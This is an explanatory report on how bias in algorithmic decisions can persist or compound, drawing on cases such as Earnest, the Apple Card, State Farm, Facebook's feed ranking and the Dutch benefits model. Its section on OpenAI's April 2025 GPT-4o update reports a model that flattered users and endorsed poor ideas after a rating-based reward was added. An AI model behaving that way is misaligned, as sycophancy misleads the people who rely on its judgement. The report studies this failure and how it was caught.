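Enforcement records can cover a longer period than an audit because investigators can demand old documents. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, published by the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office on 10 July 2025, made public a case against Earnest, a company that issues and refinances student loans. The details are in the settlement document, the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*. Earnest denies the allegations, and the settlement is not an admission.

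| Practice that the state objected to | When Earnest used it | Time until the case became public |
|---|---|---|
| An input based on the default rate of the applicant's college | Until 13 September 2017 | Nearly 8 years after it ended |
| Staff overrides of the models' approvals and prices | Until 2018 | About 7 years after they ended |
| A model for new student loans, designed to copy earlier refinancing decisions | Product launched in 2019 | About 6 years after the launch |
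| Automatic refusal of applicants without at least a green card | Until 30 June 2023 | 2 years after it ended |

The first input, the Cohort Default Rate, is a government figure for the average default rate among a college's former students. Earnest's refinancing model gave it a subscore that counted towards the applicant's total. According to the state, this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. Staff had chosen the model's inputs and weights expecting them to predict default.

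Staff could also overrule the model. The written policy required a senior officer or committee to approve exceptions, but until 2018 individual underwriters changed both approvals and prices. They could, for example, give a discount to someone with a job at a top law firm. The state found no written policy on how to make such exceptions and no practice of recording them.

These gaps in the records limit what anyone can reconstruct. Kozodoi and colleagues note that a lender can change its scoring rules and still use its old data properly if it has documented every change. Unrecorded overrides create the harder problem that Bücker describes, because approvals then depend on information that is not in the data. In Kozodoi and colleagues' simulations, their own reject inference method performed worse than an older statistical correction designed for hidden influences once staff overrode more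 than about a fifth of decisions.

The third row of the table describes how old decisions can keep influencing new ones after the people and rules that produced them are gone. The state alleges that Earnest designed its model for new student loans, "in part or in whole", to replicate its refinancing decisions. A model that predicts repayment can be corrected when borrowers do better than expected, but one that copies past approvals gets no such correction because repayment isn't its target. Earnest had dropped the Cohort Default Rate before it launched the new product, but a model trained to reproduce decisions that depended on this rate could partly recover its effect from related inputs, such as a college's rank. The settlement bans both the Cohort Default Rate and college rank as inputs.

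Nobody has shown that this happened, or how large the effect was. The document doesn't specify which years' decisions the new model copied, and the state alleges that Earnest never tested its models for unequal effects on different groups. The case therefore shows how a skew could pass from one model to the next, but it provides no measurements of skew in either model. Copying alone would tend to preserve a skew, not enlarge it.

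Earnest's explanations to applicants may also have hidden why they were refused. Staff who refused an application had to pick reasons from a menu, which at various times left out some of the educational inputs that the models used. If the real reason was missing, they picked another. An investigator counting the recorded reasons could therefore find few refusals linked to an applicant's college, even if many had depended on it.

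Under the settlement, Earnest must test its models for fairness every year and keep an inventory of each model's training data, parameters, dates of use and test results. It must also store the inputs, prediction, decision and price for each application, along with any later default. It must document each automated decision and keep the documents for four years. If the four-year rule had applied earlier, Earnest could have discarded the documents for a September 2017 refusal in September 2021, nearly four years before the case became public.

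### The Apple Card inquiry

A large difference between two customers' credit limits can have an ordinary explanation. Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card in August 2019. That November, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the bank had given him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. One of Apple's co-founders described a similar gap. Many people suspected that the bank's algorithm discriminated against women.

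The complaints led the New York State Department of Financial Services to investigate, and it published its findings in *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). The department examined nearly 400,000 applications from New York, made between the card's launch and the first complaints. It used regression analysis to compare men and women with similar credit characteristics and found that they had similar outcomes. It found no evidence of deliberate discrimination or of a neutral rule that unlawfully harmed one group.

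The bank could also explain its decision about every person who had complained to the department. Spouses often had different credit records, though many couples believed that sharing their finances entitled them to equal terms. In some couples, only one spouse was named on the mortgage. The department did criticise the bank's customer service. Customers had to wait six months before they could appeal against a credit limit, and staff couldn't explain the original decision to the entrepreneur. After the complaints, the bank dropped the waiting period.

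This is good evidence against the charge that the bank treated similar men and women differently. But the comparison takes the credit records as given, and an older inequality may have shaped them. A spouse who isn't named on the mortgage builds no credit history from years of payments, and a thin record then leads to a lower limit on the next card. The department warned that past lending data can carry "legacy bias" into new models. It gave the example of payday lenders, which rarely report repaid loans to credit agencies, although unpaid ones often appear in credit reports. Someone who repaid nine such loans and missed the tenth might have only the tenth on record.

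The department's method can also give a different result from the profit test. Coots and colleagues explain that if a model doesn't use race or gender, an audit that adjusts for all of the model's inputs should find no effect of either. The platform they studied might well have passed such an audit, even though its prices didn't match the risk of lending to women or Black borrowers. An auditor needs repayment data to find that error, and a new credit card has produced very little after three months.

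The Apple Card also provides a small example of exploration, because Goldman Sachs learned from lending to people it would otherwise have refused. In the months after the launch, the bank offered some applicants with little or no credit history a second assessment based on their past purchases from Apple. Those who passed got a credit limit of at most $2,500, which capped the bank's possible losses. The bank ended the programme after concluding that the purchase data didn't make its decisions more accurate.

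From June 2020, the bank invited some refused applicants to join a programme that promised a card to those who completed steps such as paying down debt and making payments on time. By March 2021, more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had succeeded. Such a programme can weaken lock-in because it gives the bank new information about people it has refused, but only about those willing and able to complete the steps.

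### Measured errors and inferred growth

The lenders' records contain direct measurements of two parts of the mechanism: outcomes are missing on a large scale, and risk estimates can be wrong for whole groups. The skew's growth over successive rounds is still an inference, because no one measured the same skew before and after retraining at any of these lenders.

Kozodoi and colleagues couldn't replay the process with Monedo's data, so they simulated it. In each of 500 rounds, an invented lender scored new applicants, accepted those below a risk cutoff, saw how their loans turned out and retrained its model on all the customers it had accepted so far. A test on accepted customers predicted that 1.4 per cent of approvals would go bad, but the true figure was about 21 per cent. On average, the lender's share of bad loans was six percentage points higher than it would have been with a model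 trained on everyone's outcomes.

However, the lender's decisions slowly improved as it collected data on more loans, so the error didn't compound, although the decisions stayed worse than those of the model with complete data. This simulation tested the effect of missing outcomes alone, because new applicants always came from the same population and a refusal never made anyone poorer or discouraged anyone from applying.

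Lending bias can grow only if a lender's errors also change borrowers or their records. Duarte and Fonseca measured one such effect, the extra defaults that a lower credit score can cause. To find out whether its own errors compound, a lender would also have to measure how much those extra defaults raise its next model's estimate of the same people's risk.

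## Cases from customer service, recommendation and public agencies

Outside lending, the evidence comes from court filings, leaked company documents and regulators' reports. People produced these records to win disputes or assign blame, so they contain many dates but few repeated measurements.

### State Farm's screening of insurance claims

Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Illinois, sued State Farm, the largest home insurer in the United States, in December 2022 over its handling of claims. Riian Wynn joined the case in March 2023. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that State Farm has used software since at least 2018 to predict which claims might be fraudulent. Simple claims go straight to payment, while others get extra checks. The plaintiffs believe the software flags Black homeowners' claims more often because it learned from biased housing and claims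 data or uses inputs that correlate with race.

Wynn's case allows an unusually close comparison between two claims. In March 2022, a storm blew the roof covering off her townhouse and the three attached to it. She and a White neighbour, also insured by State Farm, filed claims on the same day for similar damage. According to the complaint, State Farm asked Wynn for more documents and inspections than her neighbour, and her claim took about three months longer. But the difference could also have arisen because different employees handled the two claims.

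The broader evidence is a 2021 YouGov survey of 648 White and 151 Black State Farm policyholders in six Midwestern states.

| Experience with a claim | White policyholders | Black policyholders |
|---|---|---|
| State Farm paid within a month | 39% | 30% |
| State Farm asked for extra paperwork | 46% | 64% |
| The claim took three or more contacts with staff | 49% | 58% |

With samples of this size, chance would typically move each gap by four or five percentage points. The 18-point gap in paperwork is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the two 9-point gaps are less certain. The survey also asked how each claim ended, but the complaint doesn't list any racial gap in those results.

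The survey can't show whether software caused the gaps. Black and White policyholders may have had different kinds of damage, and the complaint doesn't mention any adjustment for this. There is also no independent baseline, such as claims that staff sorted without software, and human adjusters might have treated the two groups just as differently. Because YouGov asked only once, the survey can't show whether the gaps had grown since 2018.

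### The alleged loop in fraud detection

The complaint alleges a feedback loop. It quotes the Center for Economic Justice, a consumer group that warned insurance regulators: "You can't find fraud in a claim you don't investigate." If an insurer checks Black customers' claims more often, it will find more fraud among them, and the complaint argues that this leads to "continuing and increasing scrutiny".

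Whether scrutiny would increase depends on how the insurer uses its findings. Suppose it gets 1,000 claims from each of two groups, and 5 per cent of the claims in each group are fraudulent. It investigates 100 random claims from the first group and 200 from the second, and recognises every fraud it investigates. On average, it finds 5 frauds in the first group and 10 in the second.

A model that treats all the other claims as honest then estimates fraud rates of 0.5 and 1 per cent. If the insurer divides its next 300 investigations in the same proportion, it will again investigate 100 and 200 claims. As in the Pólya urn, the unequal scrutiny continues but doesn't increase on average. It would increase if the insurer responded more strongly, for example by investigating only the group with the higher estimate. If the model were instead trained only on investigated claims, it would estimate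 a fraud rate of 5 per cent in both groups, and the error would disappear.

Nobody has established which of these descriptions fits State Farm, or whether its software learns from its own investigations at all.

### What the court has decided

In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois allowed part of the case to continue. Judge Virginia Kendall dismissed two claims under the Fair Housing Act, the federal law against housing discrimination, but kept a third, about discrimination in services connected with the sale of a home. This claim concerns disparate impact, meaning that a policy harms one group more than another, whatever its purpose.

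For such a claim, the plaintiffs need a statistical gap, a specific policy and a causal link between them. Kendall found all three plausible, but a judge at this stage has to accept the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true. State Farm had criticised the survey's methods, and she left that dispute for later. The phrase "vicious cycle" appears in her summary of the plaintiffs' allegations and is not a finding.

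State Farm denies the allegations. In the parties' *Joint Initial Status Report* (2023), it said that it hadn't screened either plaintiff's claim for fraud. If that is correct, fraud software can't explain the delay in Wynn's claim, although the survey's results would still need an explanation.

The case then moved to discovery, in which each side must give the other relevant evidence. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*, a magistrate judge wrote in February 2024 that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether the alleged tools existed, and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure". He ordered the parties to identify the tools first and left statistics on all customers' claims for a second phase.

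The case has moved slowly since then. In April 2024, the court paused the plaintiffs' demands for evidence from seven outside companies, including two software suppliers named in the complaint, while it considered State Farm's request for a protective order. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Notification of Docket Entry* (2025), the court granted State Farm's request in January 2025, though the plaintiffs may raise the matter again. It also rejected most of the plaintiffs' request to make State Farm hand over more material.

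The Clearinghouse reports that discovery was continuing in February 2026, and Bailey's *Insurance AI Under Fire for Alleged Racial Bias* described the case as still in discovery some months later. The public record contains no finding that State Farm discriminated and no evidence that a feedback loop made its treatment of Black customers worse. To test for a loop, the plaintiffs would need the claims, investigations and software scores for each year since 2018, much of which belongs to the second phase.

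### Whether customers punish a biased company

No publicly documented case from customer service proves that early bias compounds. A simulation gives some indirect evidence about what might happen over time, including whether customers would notice and leave.

Ukanwa and Rust (2020), in *Algorithmic Discrimination in Service*, modelled banks that decide whether to lend to people from two groups. One group is more profitable on average, but individuals vary. The bank can't observe an applicant's true value, so it combines a score *S* with the average value *A* of the applicant's group:

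Expected value = γ*S* + (1 − γ)*A*

Here γ (gamma) is the reliability of the score, from 0 to 1. It is the variance of true value within a group divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the score's errors. A noisy score has a low γ, so the bank relies more on the group average.

In one illustration, γ is 0.5 and the group averages are 723 and 640. Two applicants, one from each group, both have a score of 550 and would be equally valuable customers. The bank expects a value of 636.5 from the first and 595 from the second. If it lends only when the expected value is above 600, it accepts the first and refuses the second, even though it has no prejudice and its averages are correct. With a γ of 0.9, the gap between the two estimates would fall from 41.5 to 8.3 points.

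Ukanwa and Rust proved that using group averages makes a bank more profitable if it has no competitors. They then simulated a city with 200 consumers and four banks, only two of which used group averages. In each of 300 periods, some consumers each applied to one bank, preferring nearby banks and banks that had offered loans to many of the people they knew. The researchers ran 256 simulations, one for each combination of high and low values of eight factors, including the noise in the scores and the influence of word of mouth.

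The table shows the averages when the difference between the groups stayed constant.

| Measure | Banks that used group averages | Banks that ignored them |
|---|---|---|
| Profit per loan | $72.83 | $69.05 |
| Share of all applicants | 47.6% | 52.4% |
| Cumulative profit | $240,966 | $255,438 |

The banks that ignored group averages earned about 5 per cent less on each loan but 6 per cent more in total, because they attracted more applicants. Consumers from the less favoured group learned where their acquaintances had got loans and applied there. A manager who watched only profit per loan would have kept the biased policy, even though it earned less in total.

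The result required both word of mouth and a competitor with a different policy. When two banks with different policies competed without word of mouth, their profits didn't differ significantly. Word of mouth also made no significant difference when both banks had the same policy, since the other bank was no better for a dissatisfied applicant.

In another version, the less profitable group gradually caught up with the other. The two policies then earned almost the same profit per loan, and the banks that ignored group averages finished with about 9 per cent more in total.

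Ukanwa and Rust calibrated the model with empirical data in a later version of the paper, *Algorithmic Bias in Service* (2021). In the simulation, companies that used group data fell behind in demand within five years. Ukanwa and Rust estimate that TikTok would lose more than 70 million visitors a month at the same rate. This estimate goes well beyond the simulation, because the simulated companies screen people and refuse some of them, which a video site doesn't do.

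This sampling feedback loop reduces the biased bank's profits but may not correct its bias, because the bank learns less about a group as its members stop applying. Ukanwa and Rust recommend that companies that keep using group data seek more contact with different groups and reduce the errors in their scores.

Word of mouth may also work poorly in insurance. According to Huskey and Wynn's complaint, only about 5 per cent of policyholders file a claim in a given year, so most customers have no recent experience to share. Those who do file can rarely compare their treatment with anyone else's. Wynn could because her neighbour had the same insurer and suffered the same damage in the same storm.

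Customers can also spread a false alarm, as some did over the Apple Card. Ukanwa and Rust begin both versions of their paper with that case.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

A bias introduced into ChatGPT became obvious much faster. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed poor ideas and encouraged doubts and anger that it should have questioned.

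OpenAI explained on 2 May that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the ratings could teach the model to agree too readily. OpenAI believed that this reward and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It didn't publish a test that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, so their exact contribution is unknown.

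The tests before the release failed partly because they also relied on users' approval. A small group of users had tried the new version and seemed to like it, as one would expect with a model that flatters people. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company gave more weight to the favourable results.

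Users complained over the weekend. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, 28 April, which took about a day.

Users' ratings of one version helped shape the next, creating a feedback loop. The episode shows that ratings can help push a model in a bad direction, but not whether the sycophancy would have grown over further updates, because OpenAI withdrew the update after one release. Going back to the earlier version removed the shift before training could build on it, much like the restarts in Roe and colleagues' experiments.

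### Facebook's reward for comments and reshares

Facebook's staff had evidence of a problem with its news feed for years before the public saw it. In January 2018, the company changed the feed to favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family, and presented the change as a way to improve users' well-being. Internal documents that the Wall Street Journal published in September 2021 showed that the company had also worried about a fall in comments and other activity.

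The documents described a points system in which a like earned a post one point, an emoji reaction five and a substantial comment 30, with adjustments for how close the people were. Before those adjustments, a post with 100 likes and no comments would get 100 points, while a post with ten likes and ten long comments would get 310, whether the comments were angry or friendly.

The early skew was in Facebook's scoring rule, and the alleged loop ran through the people who wrote posts. Publishers and political parties saw which posts spread and produced more like them. Facebook then had different posts to rank than it would have had under the old rule, and people's reactions to those posts guided later rankings.

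According to an internal Facebook report from 2019, a political party in Poland estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 per cent negative, and it blamed the new algorithm. This is close to a measurement of how negativity grew, but it is one party's estimate of its own posts. Polish politics might also have become more hostile for other reasons, and there was no comparable country where Facebook had kept the old ranking.

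Facebook's researchers found that misinformation and toxic or violent material were unusually common among reshared posts. This alone doesn't prove that the 2018 change caused the problem, since people may always have preferred to share such material.

Stronger evidence came in September 2020, when Facebook, which had already reduced the angry emoji's weight, cut it to zero. The Washington Post reported in October 2021 that, according to the company's data scientists, users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and their activity didn't fall. This suggests that the weight had been promoting harmful posts without benefiting Facebook, but it doesn't show how much of the harm had built up since 2018.

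Facebook was slower to act on the problem than to notice it. The head of the news site BuzzFeed warned the company in 2018 that the feed was rewarding divisive posts, and Facebook's own staff proposed several changes. In spring 2020, Facebook stopped using predicted chains of reshares to promote posts about politics and health. According to an internal note, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, didn't want to extend the change to other subjects if it substantially reduced the interactions that the 2018 change was meant to increase. Facebook responded to the 2021 reports by arguing that a ranking change wasn't the source of the world's divisions. The documents concern what Facebook promoted and how some publishers and parties reacted, and they don't support the broader claim that the ranking change was the source of those divisions.

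### The British visa streaming tool

In Britain, the alleged loop was partly visible in the government's own rules. SCL's *Home Office to change visa streaming algorithm* reports that the Home Office, the interior ministry, had used a "streaming tool" since 2015 to rate visa applications red, amber or green. Caseworkers examined red applications more closely and had to justify any approval to a more senior officer. According to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020), about 99.5 per cent of green applications succeeded, compared with 48.59 per cent of red ones.

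The Home Office kept a list of "suspect" nationalities, and the tool automatically rated their applications red. A nationality could get onto the list through a high number of "adverse events", which included refused applications as well as visa overstays and illegal work. The Home Office's earlier refusals could therefore count against later applicants of the same nationality.

Suppose 1,000 people of one nationality apply, and 1 per cent of those admitted overstay. At the green approval rate, the Home Office refuses 5 and about 10 overstay, which makes about 15 adverse events. At the red rate, it refuses 514 and about 5 overstay, which makes about 519. The red rate produces about 35 times as many adverse events, although the applicants are no more likely to overstay.

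This example is an extreme case because it assumes that the rating alone caused the lower success rate. Some red applications were probably weaker for other reasons. An accurate tool would also produce a gap between red and green, so we can't use the gap to determine how strong the loop was, or even whether the tool was biased.

If the loop worked as described, it would more naturally lead to lock-in than to unlimited growth. A nationality on the list already had the worst rating, and continued refusals could keep it there. The Home Office also had a selective labels problem, because it could not observe what refused applicants would have done if admitted. In effect, it treated each of these unknown outcomes as a bad one.

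### What the Home Office conceded

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the tool in court with support from Foxglove, a non-profit that works on technology and law. Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020) gives the charity's side, since the two barristers represented it. The charity argued that the tool discriminated by race, that the feedback loop made it irrational, and that a red rating encouraged caseworkers to look for reasons to refuse. To support the last point, Foxglove cited a 2017 report by the government's borders inspector, which had called the tool a "de facto decision-making tool".

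The Home Office confirmed in a letter that nationality was one of the factors in the ratings. According to Computer Weekly, it also admitted having a list of countries it considered riskier but refused to name them. It denied that the tool was discriminatory, and none of the published accounts includes an admission that refusals had kept any nationality on the list.

On 3 August 2020, before the case reached a hearing, the Home Office agreed to stop using the tool, and it suspended it on 7 August. Statewatch's *Threat of legal challenge forces Home Office to abandon racist visa algorithm* quotes the department's promise to finish a redesign by 30 October and to assess the effects on equality and data protection. Monckton Chambers calls the case the first known successful legal challenge to an algorithmic decision-making system, but no judge decided whether the tool had discriminated or whether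 the loop had worked as the claimants described.

Measuring the rule's effect would require the list for each year, with refusals counted separately from overstaying and other misconduct. If a nationality stayed on the list only because of refusals, that would show that the rule had kept it there. Without those figures, we can't tell how many people the rule harmed, only that it allowed past refusals to affect future ratings.

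### The Dutch childcare benefits model

Official bodies in the Netherlands established much more about the bias, though not about its growth. The Benefits Office, part of the tax administration, introduced a risk model for childcare benefits in 2013. The model scored applications, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the reviewers got no explanation of why an application had a high score.

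The model was also self-learning, so it adjusted its predictions using examples of correct and incorrect applications. This could create the same kind of feedback loop as in the insurance example. If the model treated unchecked applications as correct, checking foreign nationals more often would have made them appear more likely to make mistakes.

An incorrect application also isn't necessarily fraudulent, since a missing signature can make a form incorrect. A model that learns from such examples may pick out people who have difficulty with Dutch paperwork, even if all the labels are accurate.

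The Dutch Data Protection Authority reported in July 2020 that the Benefits Office's use of nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory. The office had stopped using nationality in the model in October 2018. The authority later fined the tax administration €2.75 million for this and two other misuses of nationality data. These findings establish that the agency wrongly treated nationality as a sign of risk, but not that the self-learning element increased the effect of nationality over time.

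The model was also only one part of a larger scandal. Officials wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or demanded that they repay large sums, often the full benefit, after minor mistakes. Some of these cases began when staff opened investigations of whole childcare agencies without using the model. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the next month. The harsh repayment rules, and the officials and courts that applied them, contributed to the harm along with the algorithm.

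### Delays between the first error and public evidence

The next table gives the main dates. For State Farm, both the starting date and the bias itself are still only alleged.

| Case | Start | Public evidence | End or correction | Delay before public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Farm's claims software | 2018 or earlier | Lawsuit in December 2022 | None established | About 4 years or more |
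| GPT-4o update | 24–25 April 2025 | Users' complaints within days | Withdrawal from 28 April 2025 | Days |
| Facebook's ranking change | January 2018 | Internal documents in September 2021 | Partial changes in 2020 | 3 years and 8 months |
| British visa tool | 2015 | Inspector's report in 2017 and legal challenge settled in 2020 | Suspension on 7 August 2020 | 2 to 5 years |
| Dutch benefits model | 2013 | Regulator's report in July 2020 | End of nationality input in October 2018 | About 7 years |

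GPT-4o's fault was easy to find because one person could recognise it in one conversation, without knowing how the model treated other users. A homeowner whose claim takes eight months, or a visa applicant who is refused, can't tell from that result whether another group is treated better. The insurer or ministry has the records needed for the comparison but may not want to publish them.

A company that finds one fault quickly may still miss a less obvious one. If GPT-4o had become slightly more agreeable with each of twenty updates, users might have adjusted to the change, and no release would have looked unusual compared with the one before.

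In the Dutch case, the correction came 21 months before the regulator's report. An auditor who examined only the model in use in 2020 would have found no nationality input, although the people that input had helped select for checks were still dealing with the consequences.

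## Tracing a bias back to its origin

Even complete and accurate records can fit two different accounts of how a bias began. Suppose a lender serves two groups of customers, A and B. In its first year, it made fifty loans to each group at 10 per cent interest, and seven borrowers from B defaulted. Its log contains the same figures for each of the next nine years.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
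| Applications | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Loans approved | 800 | 500 |
| Interest rate | 10% | 16% |
| Borrowers who defaulted | 8% | 14% |

In the unequal-risk history, group B is riskier from the start. Staff interview B's applicants, keep no notes and approve the less risky half. Of those 500 people, 14 per cent default whatever interest they pay, and 24 per cent of the 500 refused applicants would default if they got loans.

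In the bad-luck history, the two groups are equally safe, and the interviews reveal nothing. At 10 per cent interest, 8 per cent of B's applicants would default. Four defaults in the first fifty loans would have been typical, but seven occurred, so the lender's model put the risk at 14 per cent. The lender approved fewer people from B and raised their interest rate by six points. Each extra point of interest adds one point to the default rate, so 14 per cent of the next borrowers defaulted. The retrained model estimated 14 per cent again, as it has every year since.

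The first year is a weak clue, since exactly seven defaults in fifty loans are nearly three times as likely if the true risk is 14 per cent as if it is 8 per cent. The other nine years don't help distinguish the two histories. A better algorithm wouldn't help either, because both histories produce the same log, and any method that uses only the log must return the same answer for both.

The lender could find out with a trial. It would approve 1,000 applicants from B at random, without interviews, and charge a random half of them 10 per cent and the others 16 per cent. The table shows the default rates the lender should expect.

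| Applicants from group B | Unequal-risk history | Bad-luck history |
|---|---|---|
| Approved as usual, at 16% interest | 14% | 14% |
| Approved at random, at 16% interest | 19% | 14% |
| Approved at random, at 10% interest | 19% | 8% |

The random approvals show how the refused applicants would have repaid, and the random rates show how many defaults the interest itself causes. With 500 loans at each interest rate, the difference in default rates typically varies by a little over two percentage points by chance, so a six-point effect would probably be visible.

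People who accept a loan at 16 per cent may differ from those who accept one at 10 per cent. *Observing Unobservables* (Karlan and Zinman, 2009) describes an experiment with a South African lender that controlled for this difference. The lender mailed offers at random interest rates, then gave some of the people who had accepted a high rate a lower one. Those borrowers had accepted the same offer as the ones who paid the high rate, so a difference in repayment between the two groups had to come from the terms of the loan.

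### Obstacles to attribution

Attribution means establishing which event, component or party caused a bias that someone finds later. This is hard partly because nobody can charge one person two interest rates on the same loan and compare the results. Evidence about causes therefore comes from groups and may never settle an individual's case. In the bad-luck history, the lender would approve 800 of B's applicants if it treated them like A's, so the bias accounts for 300 of the 500 refusals in B. If the applicants look alike, each refused person has a 60 per cent chance of being one of the 300, and no record can show who they are.

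Old versions of the model may also be gone. Composer's developers release a new version every five hours, or about 1,750 a year. An investigator who has every version can find a sudden change in 11 tests by testing the middle version, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. If the developers overwrite each version with the next, the investigator can test only the latest.

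The inputs can disappear as well. Kozodoi and colleagues point out that a new privacy rule or a change of data supplier may force a lender to stop using some characteristics. Its past approvals then depend on information that its current data don't contain, which is the same problem as with the interviews without notes.

The people in B may have changed too. Suppose many of them lost their jobs or savings because of the lender's early refusals and high rates, and so were riskier borrowers by the tenth year. The trial would then find high default rates at both interest rates, as in the unequal-risk history, even though the lender's mistake had caused the added risk. To discover this, an investigator would need data on B from before the first loans, or on similar people whom the lender's decisions never affected.

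A bias can also build up through changes that are too small to fail a test. Suppose the lender blocks any new model that raises a group's estimated risk by more than one percentage point over the previous version. Twelve updates of half a point each would all pass but add six points in total. Comparing each new model with a fixed early version would catch the problem at the third update. Comparing actual defaults wouldn't work, because the lender would need more than 20,000 loans under each version to detect a half-point change reliably.

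Faults that arise between components are harder to find. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) uses the term "hidden feedback loops" for systems that influence each other indirectly through the world. In the paper's example, one program chooses the products on a web page and another chooses the reviews. A change to either program alters what visitors click, which affects the other program even if the two share no code. The systems can belong to different companies, such as two investment firms whose trading models react to each other's effects on prices.

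At the lender, one model might set interest rates while another decides who sees the lender's advertisements. High rates put off the safest people in B, so fewer of them respond to the advertisements. The advertising model then stops showing them the lender's offers, and the pricing model receives data from a riskier group and raises rates again. This can happen even if each model is accurate on the data it receives.

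When components interact, it is also unclear how much of the bias each one caused. Suppose the pricing model alone would add one point to B's default rate, the advertising model alone would add one point, and together they add six. Switching off either model would remove five of the six points, so their separate effects appear to total ten. An investigator could average each model's effect over the two orders in which the lender could have introduced them, which assigns three points to each. This method is a convention for dividing responsibility, and collecting more data wouldn't establish that it was the right one.

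When several organisations take part, each may have only some of the records. This lender reports a default to a credit agency, which lowers the borrower's score. Other lenders then refuse the borrower, and the score falls further if the borrower misses more payments. If the first lender later buys the agency's scores, they partly reflect its own mistake but look like independent evidence. Getting the records from every organisation can be slow. In the State Farm case, for example, the court paused the plaintiffs' demands to seven outside companies.

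### Origin, present cause and responsibility

An investigator may want to know what started a bias, what sustains it now, or who is accountable for it, and the answers can differ. In the bad-luck history, three extra defaults started the bias, and high interest rates sustain it. The lender, which set those rates and never checked their effect, may be accountable.

The lender only needs to know what sustains the bias to stop the harm. Cutting B's rate to 10 per cent lowers defaults to 8 per cent, even if nobody ever learns about the first fifty loans. Deleting those loans from its records would achieve nothing, because the later loans now support the same estimate. OpenAI likewise restored an earlier version of GPT-4o without first working out how much each change had contributed to the sycophancy.

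The origin matters for other reasons. If a faulty data source started the bias, the same source may have affected other products, and its supplier may owe compensation. The date of the first error determines how far back the lender has to look for people it harmed. But the trial in year 10 can't establish that date. Even if it finds an 8 per cent default rate at the lower interest rate, B may have been equally safe all along, or it may have been riskier in year 1 and become safer since. The seven early defaults are consistent with both possibilities, so the origin could remain uncertain even after the present cause is clear.

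An experiment can show that a pricing rule causes defaults, but courts, regulators and contracts determine whether the lender, a software supplier or both were responsible for preventing them.

### Permanent random holdouts

A lender that wants to trace a bias later can set up a permanent random holdout when it launches a model. Each year it approves a small random share of applicants regardless of their scores and charges them the standard rate. Their defaults provide a baseline independent of the model's decisions. The gap between the model's predictions and these actual defaults measures that year's skew, and comparing the gaps across years shows whether the skew is growing, persisting or shrinking.

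To estimate an 8 per cent default rate with a typical chance error of one percentage point, the lender needs a holdout of about 740 random loans. A district with fifty loans a year would take almost 15 years to supply them, even if the lender made every loan there at random. The lender could combine similar districts, but might then miss a skew that affects only one of them.

A holdout also interrupts only the lender's own feedback loop. People in it may still have poor credit records because of other lenders' decisions, or because this lender refused them in an earlier year. On a video site, users who get random recommendations still choose from videos that people made to do well in the normal ranking. A holdout that starts in year 6 can measure the skew from then on, but not the skew in year 1.

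### Weighting by recorded probabilities

A lender can learn more from a small number of random approvals if it records each applicant's probability of approval. Suppose it scores 1,000 applicants, approves the 400 with the highest scores and gives each of the other 600 a 5 per cent chance of approval, which produces 30 more loans. Twenty of the 400 default, as do six of the 30. The default rate among borrowers is 26/430, or 6 per cent, but this understates the risk across all 1,000 applicants because the lender approved so few people with low scores.

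Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this. Let *N* be the number of applicants, *p*ᵢ the probability that the lender would approve applicant *i*, and *D*ᵢ a number that is 1 if the person defaulted and 0 if not. The sum runs over approved applicants only:

Estimated default rate = (1/*N*) Σ *D*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ

Someone with a 5 per cent chance of approval counts as 1/0.05 = 20 people, because on average the lender refused 19 similar applicants for each one it approved. The estimate is (20 × 1 + 6 × 20)/1,000, or 14 per cent.

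Such large weights make the result unstable. If eight of the 30 had defaulted instead of six, the estimate would have been 18 per cent. The formula also fails completely for people with no chance of approval, because they have no outcomes to weight. Kozodoi and colleagues note that a reweighted set of past customers still misses the kinds of applicants found only in the refused group.

The lender should store each approval probability when it makes the decision, because a later reconstruction can be wrong. If an investigator wrongly put the 30 borrowers' chance of approval at 10 per cent, each would count as ten people and the estimate would fall to 8 per cent. Unrecorded interviews or staff overrides can cause such errors.

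A "doubly robust" estimate combines the weights with a model's predictions of the missing outcomes, and it is right on average if either part is correct. Kozodoi and colleagues explain that this is difficult in lending because a lender that never sees how refused applicants would have repaid has little basis for those predictions. The method also doesn't work with measures that depend on ranking applicants against each other, which lenders commonly use to judge their models.

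### Replaying history without the early data

If a lender has saved its old models and data, it can go back to an early version, remove the suspect records and repeat the later training. But the early error may also have shaped the later records. The compounding lender that retrained on all its loans had a skew of 5.4 percentage points by round 5, all of it due to two extra defaults in its first year. Here is the skew that different replays would produce.

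| Replay | Skew in round 5 |
|---|---|
| Use all records unchanged | 5.4 |
| Delete the first year's loans | 5.8 |
| Correct the two surplus defaults and keep all later records | 4.6 |
| Correct them and recalculate how later borrowers would have behaved | 0 |

Deleting the first year's loans makes the skew larger, because the later loans are more distorted. An investigator who stopped there could conclude that the early data had been limiting the skew. Only the last replay gives the right answer, and it requires knowing how interest rates affect defaults, which the lender would have to learn from an experiment.

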